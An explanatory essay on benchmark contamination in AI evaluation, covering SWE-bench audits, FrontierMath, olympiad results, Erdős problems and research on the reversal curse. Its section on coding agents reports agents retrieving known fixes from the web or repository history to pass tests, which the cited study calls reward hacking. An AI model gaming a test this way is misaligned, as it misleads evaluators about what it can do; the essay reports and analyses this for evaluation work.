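For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of progress in AI programming. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code containing it, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and remove those with faulty tests or vague descriptions.

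OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

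They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for an able programmer. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. In one of these tasks, a program has to read Python's type hints, but the tests fail any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. For example, one description covers a single bug in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

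The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Flaws in the benchmark may therefore have caused most of the leading models' remaining failures.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out what they remembered about each task. GPT-5 had access to the official fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the task description, the exact code change and the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment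 word for word. GPT-5.2 also produced an official fix, but its prompt included a phrase that nearly states what the fix does, so that example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the answer.

These cases show that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks, but not how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI gives no score with the leaked tasks removed. Its best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which was not specified in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting of that name. If all 31 passes came from such knowledge, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where it would be harder to notice.

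When a task's tests check for a requirement that the task doesn't state, a pass is better evidence that a model has seen the answer than that it can program, since a skilled programmer who had never seen the fix would almost certainly fail. A failure on such a task is almost no evidence of anything. Correcting the scores only for leaks would therefore have underestimated the models, while correcting only for the faulty tests would have overestimated them.

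OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of recall and no model that recited a complete fix from memory. A few months later, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

### Coding agents that look up the fix

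Because these benchmarks use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, an agent with internet access may be able to find the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, Jain measured how often this happens. Cursor sells a programming tool and has its own model, Composer. An automated auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. The model usually found the fix on the public web, but sometimes found it in the project's saved history, which was still on the test machine.

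Cursor then removed the history, blocked the internet except for downloading software packages, and ran the test again.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, normal access | SWE-Bench Pro, restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, Composer lost 7.5, and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 at its highest listed setting.

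The leak raised Opus 4.8's score by less than the 63% figure suggests. That figure corresponds to about 55 of the model's 87 points, but the model lost only 14, about a sixth of its score, when it could no longer look anything up. If the auditor was right, the model relied on retrieval for most of the tasks it passed, but it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those by other, harder means.

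Even the 14 points are uncertain. Blocking the internet also blocks documentation that an honest programmer would consult, so lost access to fixes may not explain the whole drop. But the restrictions don't remove fixes that the model memorized in training, so the remaining 73% may still be too high. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a reason to find fault with public benchmarks, since it promotes its own private one as an alternative, but it also published a larger drop for its own model than for its rival's.

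*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.2's score fell 21.48 points under rules that prevent such shortcuts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple precaution, which is to run the test without network access and delete all project history dated after the bug report.

Whether a looked-up fix should count depends on the claim being made. A company that wants its bugs fixed may be glad that an agent checks for an existing fix. But the restricted score is a better guide to how the agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed, because there is no fix to look up.

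### Ten Erdős problems in the literature

The same confusion between finding an answer and working it out led to an embarrassing claim in October 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved 10 "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had partial results on 11 others. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which Weil later deleted.

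Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. His site listed the problems as open because he had not known about the papers.

All ten answers were already in print, which fully explains the claimed mathematical success. But GPT-5 still succeeded at searching. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, and another mathematician had used it to look for forgotten solutions, and Sellke's post said only that the problems were "listed as open". Olson writes that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own, which blames the model for the mistake in Weil's post. Finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is a useful ability, and ten correct finds are good evidence that GPT-5 has it.

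AI systems have since produced new proofs for problems on Bloom's list. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that a published solution may enter the training data of later models, so a problem that was open when one model solved it may not be a fresh test for the next.

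## Successes that contamination did not explain

If leaked answers explain a model's high scores, the scores should fall sharply on problems whose answers could not have leaked. Testers can check this with a contest held after the model's training ended, questions the developer has never seen, or problems nobody has solved. GSM1k was a mild check of this kind because school arithmetic is easy, and the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop on it. Such checks matter more on problems that trained mathematicians find hard.

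### Contests held after training

The prediction seemed to come true in March 2025. The best reasoning models were doing well on the AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of these models on that month's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a harder contest that requires full written proofs. Human experts graded the proofs. The first models tested earned less than 5% of the marks on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that week, earned about a quarter. The paper concludes that the models had "substantial limitations" in writing rigorous proofs.

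The low scores are consistent with contamination, but the difference between the contests explains them more simply. The AIME also has new problems every year, but it requires only final answers, while the olympiad requires proofs. Training that rewards correct final answers does little to teach a model to write proofs. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models could not write olympiad proofs, but weak evidence that they had memorized the answers to easier contests.

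Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, according to *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report from Jurnalul. The olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, but OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

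In September 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind attempted the problems from the world final of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems and DeepMind reported solving 10, while the best human team solved 11. The contest's judging program runs each submission on secret test data, which leaves little room for lenient grading or lucky answers. OpenAI said that the same system judged its entry and the human teams' work, and DeepMind competed remotely under the organizers' guidance.

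In July 2026, two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced that its AI had scored a perfect 42 at the IMO, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies had a time limit for submitting solutions and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human help and that the IMO's organizers graded the work.

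Deedy Das, an investor, then said that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and a start-up called Axiom Math, had scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself. These scores deserve less weight. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, and a grader that overlooks gaps in a proof can turn a good score into a perfect one. Das also ran his test after the problems became public, so a model with web access might have found help online.

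Contamination does not explain the official results. The organizers keep the problems secret until the contest, so nobody could have trained a model on the solutions unless the organizers had leaked them.

### FrontierMath and the problems OpenAI could not see

Student contests draw on a limited range of mathematics. FrontierMath covers most major branches, with original, unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organization Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. A model can reason at length and run programs before submitting an answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check.

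*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, at 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. The best score corresponds to three of the 48 private problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% for the company's new model. The accompanying table gives 97.6%, according to noze's commentary on the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra soon solved the only problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

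These problems were private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many contributing mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. In a forum thread, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and one reader advised getting that agreement in writing.

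OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private items in FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 28 than on the other 20. Epoch AI's posts *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give enough detail to compare the two sets.

| Model | Whole set | Problems OpenAI could see | Held-out problems |
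|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 (31%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. Overfitting would mean that the model had adapted to the particular questions its developer had seen.

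That is a fair reading, but the comparison could still miss a small leak. With GPT-5.2 Pro's figures, the earlier formula becomes 0.18 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.50, which gives a leak rate *c* of about −0.64. A leak rate can't be negative, so either the gap arose by chance or the held-out problems were easier. Easier problems would raise the held-out score and mask any help from leaked solutions. Comparing the scores of a rival company's model on the same two sets would show whether one was easier.

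On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro solved more of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than of the rest (42%). That would make *c* about 0.17 if the two sets were equally hard. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the model's gap on Tier 4.

Astra's score largely rules out contamination as the explanation for its success on Tier 4. After corrections in June 2026, the tier had 41 private problems, and a score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of them. It therefore missed at most one of those that Epoch had withheld, a result that leaked solutions could not have produced.

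### What the faulty problems did to the scores

Part of the rise from 6.3% to 97.6% came from those corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found the first faults in January 2026, in two Tier 4 problems. In one of them, the grading program had marked correct answers from five OpenAI models or settings as wrong. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

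Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, and Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven.

A model that could solve every sound problem would have scored well below 100% on the old version. If no model could pass a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 successes came from about 30 sound problems, so it solved about 60% of those, compared with its reported score of 38%, and o4-mini's three successes amount to about 10%. The corrections may therefore account for much of the last jump, from 38% to 97.6%, but for little of the progress since July 2025.

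The errors could also explain an older pessimistic estimate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based its estimate on many repeated runs, in which models kept solving the same problems and seldom solved new ones. Even much better models would show the same pattern if many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong answer keys.

Faulty problems can also help detect leaks. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, while a model that memorized the key passes. An unusually high number of passes on these problems would be strong evidence of memorization.

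The mathematicians who wrote the problems examined some of the models' solutions. Joel Hass, who contributed a problem in low-dimensional topology and geometry, proposed a harder version after GPT-5.2 Pro solved the original, and the model solved that too. Ken Ono, a number theorist, reviewed a solution to his problem favourably but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. According to Epoch AI, Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

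GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have avoided much of the intended work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch allows models to look up papers, and a good researcher would do the same. But the success is weaker evidence that the model could have derived the result itself.

### Problems with no known answer

A correct solution to an open problem cannot be a copy of a known one, whereas somebody already knows the answer to a held-out problem. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had produced ten new mathematical results, with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and that none of the ten had been through peer review.

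Ten successes show that Astra can solve some open problems, but not how often it succeeds. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi writes that OpenAI asked the model to try "a bunch of open math problems". The success rate depends on how many problems it tried.

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply that missing number. Thomas Bloom picked 68 problems that he considered important and difficult from those still open on his website in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of this calibre. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It can use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers but not the internet, and it must prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

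Astra solved two of the 68. It found a counterexample to problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

No solution existed that could have leaked, so *c* was effectively zero. A system without the ability also has almost no chance of producing a proof that the checker accepts. Each success is therefore very strong evidence that Astra can solve problems like these at least some of the time. A single failure is weak evidence that it can't, since nearly all professional mathematicians would also fail.

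Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and various changes to the set-up. It does not count these towards the benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

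Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the budget is enough to explain why Astra missed them in the official run. The extra attempts also show that low budgets were not the only obstacle, since Astra made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems and solved none. In total, the extra attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run.

Writing the proof in Lean is another auxiliary factor if the question is whether a model can do the mathematics. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a known result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model might find such a proof but run out of budget while translating it into Lean.

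According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 include 15 of the 66 problems that Astra missed in the official run. Astra's failure on those 15 did not mean a solution was far off, but the other 51 were still open. Because the solutions are now public, Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff when it tests later models.

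A proof that is absent from the literature can still consist of familiar steps. When Epoch published its results, it was still waiting for mathematicians to comment on Astra's five solutions, so their novelty was uncertain. Quanta Magazine describes another AI proof that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had used successfully on the problem before, and reports that related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

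### Whether private questions keep a test useful

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and did not find that private ones lasted longer than public ones. Private benchmarks should last longer if leaks are the main reason that models reach the top of their benchmarks.

They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would produce. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). A gap of half a standard error gives an index of 0.78, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached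 that level.

Public and private benchmarks had similar indices, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With so few, one more saturated benchmark would raise the saturation rate from 25% to 50%, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from keeping questions private.

The index also does not measure contamination. Models' scores may bunch together because the models all trained on the answers, because they can all do the task, or because the test has too few questions to separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost entirely unsolved to fully solved in 14 months, and a leak is an unlikely explanation because the benchmark has held-out problems.

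Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated exposure to a fixed type of test leads developers to optimize for it, even when no questions leak. In their data, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the more consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify the cause. Models have also had more time to improve since the older tests came out.

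### Practice on similar problems

A sceptic can accept that no answers leaked and still doubt that the models have a general ability. Olympiads keep covering the same few topics, and thousands of old problems are online with their solutions. A model trained on enough of them may learn which standard method suits which type of question. It would then solve new olympiad problems without having seen the answers, but fail on a problem that needs a different approach.

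In the likelihood-ratio rule, this kind of practice raises *b*, the pass rate of systems without the ability, even when the leak rate *c* is zero. Suppose a model with a general method solves 80% of new olympiad problems and a model that has only practised the genre solves 60%. A success then multiplies the odds of a general method by only 1.3. But it is still good evidence for the narrower claim that the model can solve new olympiad problems, since a model can also gain that ability through practice.

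The results of March 2025 support the sceptic. Models that were good at finding numerical answers to contest problems were bad at writing proofs in similar mathematics, so their skill was narrower than their AIME scores suggested. The two studies in *Benchmark Contamination*, in which training on similar material inflated scores, also support the sceptic. According to Epoch AI, one FrontierMath author thinks that models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption and do not try to prove it. He had to prove it when the problem came up in his own research, and trying to do so might have revealed to the models that the truth is subtler.

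Other results are harder to explain by practice on close matches. Tier 4 problems come from many fields, and a specialist needs hours or days for a typical FrontierMath problem. Hass's harder version tested the same model on a variation it had not been given before. An open problem may resemble solved ones, but if a well-known method worked on it without much change, the people who had studied it would probably have noticed. That is less certain for neglected problems, so it matters that Bloom selected difficult and important problems.

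The reply also needs a limit on what counts as similar. Mathematicians train on solved problems too, and most new proofs combine known techniques. If a sceptic calls any problem similar once a model has solved it, no success could count as evidence of a general ability. It would be fairer for the sceptic to specify in advance how a problem must differ from the training examples to count as dissimilar, and to predict that success falls as the difference grows. Researchers could test that prediction on a model whose training data is public.

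Astra's results show that success without copied answers can still be far from general. In the same month, Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, and leaks explain neither figure. The Tier 4 score supports the claim that Astra usually solves research-level problems that have a known, checkable answer. The Erdős score shows that it can sometimes settle important open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier AI discoveries an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, which is a similarly limited claim.

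The gap between the two scores does not measure how general Astra's method is, because the Erdős problems were also harder, came with a tight budget and required proofs in Lean. A test of generality would keep those conditions the same and change only the kind of mathematics. Even a high score on the Erdős problems would not fully show how general the method is, since Epoch AI cautions that they are not a sample of mathematics as a whole.

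## What the reversal curse showed

Critics who accept that no answers leaked can still point to failures on much easier questions, such as the well-known reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn from that that B is A. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model that has seen the fact only with her name first may be unable to.

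### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, so that the facts would not already be in any model's training data. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, that is, trained it further, on short sentences stating these facts. The name always came first for 30 of the facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The training data also included 30 other facts stated in both orders, in separate sentences, to help the model learn that such facts can be stated in either order.

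The test questions used new wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 0.0% score is stronger evidence of failure than the 0.1% score, because the model only had to produce a name, and picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%. The 0.1% score was for reproducing a whole description word for word, which the model managed only half the time even in the trained order.

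A model can give a wrong answer and still have partial knowledge, as the tests of grammar showed, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. They gave descriptions to 12 fine-tuned GPT-3 models, three of each of four sizes, and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and in 11 of the 12 the random name scored slightly higher on average.

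The researchers tried to make the effect disappear. They varied the training settings, tested Meta's Llama models as well as GPT-3, and enlarged the training data to 40,000 sentences. They also replaced the celebrities with instructions on how to answer certain questions. Llama models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the question came before the answer in training, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first. Berglund and colleagues concede that some method they didn't try might have worked.

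### Celebrities and their parents

A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people, without extra training. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the mothers and fathers of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then asked it to name a child of each of the 1,573 parents it had named. It named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked about her.

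The researchers kept only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right, so its accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates this drop.

The researchers call this evidence tentative. They didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it usually put the celebrity before the parent. They also thought a slightly different prompt might raise the score, and that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without any such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child, so that kind of training probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

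### Why next-word training stores a fact in one direction

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it predicts each token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the name makes the description more likely. Because the description comes after the name, training on this sentence never rewards the model for producing the name in response to the description, which is what a question about the film's director requires.

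Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, explained the result in terms of a look-up table. His explanation appears in the discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a summary that Berglund and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. To name Tom Cruise's mother, a model must first combine "Tom" and "Cruise" into one signal. A unit in the network that responds to this signal can then make "Mary" the likely next word. The reverse requires a unit that responds to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and makes "Tom" likely. That is a separate entry in the table, and learning the first does not create it.

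In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer model. They train it on pairs such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and test it on questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?". The model's weights form a grid in which one block links each wife to her husband, and a different block would have to link each husband to his wife. For any question, let *h* be the score of the right name minus the score of a wrong one. The model answers correctly when *h* is positive for every wrong name.

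Training on the forward facts makes *h* positive for the forward questions. For a reverse question, the proof shows that *h* = 0 for all the other wives, so "Alice" scores exactly the same as any of them. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found when they compared the right name with a random one. But the proof depends on simplifications, such as representing "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" and not letting the model learn which words to attend to. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not establish it for a model like GPT-4.

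### Whether it was a failure of reasoning

In his newsletter, Gary Marcus called the result a "clear, sharp failure in reasoning" and asked how anyone could say that human-level AI was close. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) cites it as a failure at "drawing basic conclusions" and concludes that models resort to memorizing patterns in one direction. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists GPT-4's answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer among failures of logic.

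Berglund and colleagues had encouraged this reading by writing, in the abstract in their forum post, that models show "a basic failure of logical deduction". They dropped that phrase from the later abstract and added that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in the prompt.

The researchers had tested this with the invented celebrities. After three worked examples, they stated a fact in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. All four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. So the same kinds of model that scored about 0% on reversing a fact from training almost always reversed one given in the prompt.

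Marcus dismissed this success as "matching a template". His objection is reasonable, because a model could pass by copying the name from the sentence just before the question. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran a harder test in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They put a whole training set of facts into the prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model had to find the right fact among many. It reversed facts far better this way than after learning them in training. Copying the nearest name can't explain that result, though the model may still have matched the wording of the question to the right sentence.

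A different objection is that "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". As one forum commenter noted, "the apple is red" does not become "red is the apple". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that a fair test of the fact A*R*B must ask for B*R*⁻¹A, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse relation, as "son" can be of "mother". This objection doesn't explain GPT-3's failures, because Berglund and colleagues meant each invented description to fit only one person.

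### Separating word order from inverse relations

To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model has to understand that a mother's child is the inverse of a child's mother, and it has to recall the names in the opposite order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen and in what order.

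Suppose a model has seen only "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", it must understand how "father" relates to "son", but the names stay in the trained order because the question gives A and the answer is B. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but reverses the order of the names. Under the best training conditions, the models answered the first kind of question correctly more than 95% of the time, and they did far worse on the second kind. If they had failed to grasp inverse relations, they should have had trouble with the first kind too.

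The same gap appeared for relations that are the same in both directions, such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to understand. It almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training sentences had stated in both orders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order, rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations, causes most of these failures.

The models did not understand inverse relations automatically. When Zhu and colleagues put facts about new people in the prompt, accuracy was near zero for models trained on few examples of such relations and rose steeply once there were enough. They caution that models may solve some of these prompts by simple matching, because each contains only a few names. They also used template sentences and did not compare the two orders in a model already trained on ordinary text. Their result is therefore strong evidence about the cause in small models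 but only suggestive for large ones.

### Forward and backward recall in people

People also find some memories easier to retrieve in one direction. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people recalled material less well in backward order. In one from 1995, Li and Lewandowsky found that changing the look and position of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. They took this as a sign that the two directions depend on different mental processes. Berglund and colleagues also cite research on other primates, which often fail to transfer what they learned in one order to the reverse order.

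*The "Reversal Curse"*, a forum post, argues that the effect is normal for associative memory and doesn't prove that a model lacks logic. On this view, people may recall facts about a celebrity's family through the celebrity's name, so the mother's name is a poor cue. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would show the same gap as GPT-4 on the questions about Tom Cruise. A fair test would put the two questions to separate groups, because anyone who has just answered one can easily answer the other.

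The likeness to human recall is limited. Reciting a list backwards requires keeping track of a whole sequence, while the questions about invented celebrities required only one link between a name and a description. People in the recall experiments did worse backwards, but GPT-3 showed no trace of the reverse link, even in the probabilities it assigned. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no effect this stark in people.

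Marcus rejects the comparison with people because he expects a computer to make the best use of its information, whatever people's limits are. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but the human evidence is still relevant to interpreting the failure. People who stumble when reciting the alphabet backwards can still reason about the order of letters, so difficulty in recalling something backwards is not in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

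### Remedies, and what they store

The most direct remedy is to train on both orders, for instance by reversing some of the training text, and later studies found that this greatly reduces the effect. One LessWrong commenter said this side-steps the problem, because the interesting question was whether a model would learn the reverse without being shown it.

Ma and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't require training on the reverse fact. They supplemented sentences like "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call such additions an identity bridge, because each links a person to themselves and adds no information about who married whom. In their simple model, the additions change the weights that training settles on, so the block linking husbands to wives is no longer empty. They then tested the method on a Llama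 model with 1 billion parameters, using 100 randomly matched couples. The model's accuracy on the reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50%.

That counts against the view that a model of this kind can never learn a reverse link unless it trains on one. But the remedy was fragile. A plainer version, with sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", worked in the proof but failed in the Llama model, which often took a shortcut and named Bob as his own wife. The better version reached nearly 100% accuracy when the names were one-token numbers, but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. If the model had learned a general rule about marriage, its accuracy shouldn't depend so much on the length of a name.

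*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined a different remedy, training models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The researchers stated some facts in both orders, to teach the models that such facts are reversible, and tested them on other facts seen in only one order. On the invented celebrities from 2023, models given ordinary next-word training still scored near 0%. Two forms of fill-in training raised accuracy to 45% in one model and 86% in another. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would later ask for, accuracy fell to 0%.

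Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the models' internal states to see whether a fact and its reverse were stored as one item. The states for the two were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to tell fact-and-reverse pairs from other pairs of facts. In one model it did no better than chance when the other pairs were unrelated, and in the other it mostly confused reversals with different facts about the same person. They conclude that both models stored the fact and its reverse separately. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so they don't rule out a more complicated link.

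### Recent models

Reverse questions were still harder for leading models in early 2026. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, one fact was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Direct questions asked for the part of the fact that comes later in the original text, and reverse questions asked for the part that comes first. To test whether a model had stored a fact at all, the researchers gave it the text leading up to the missing words and had it fill them in.

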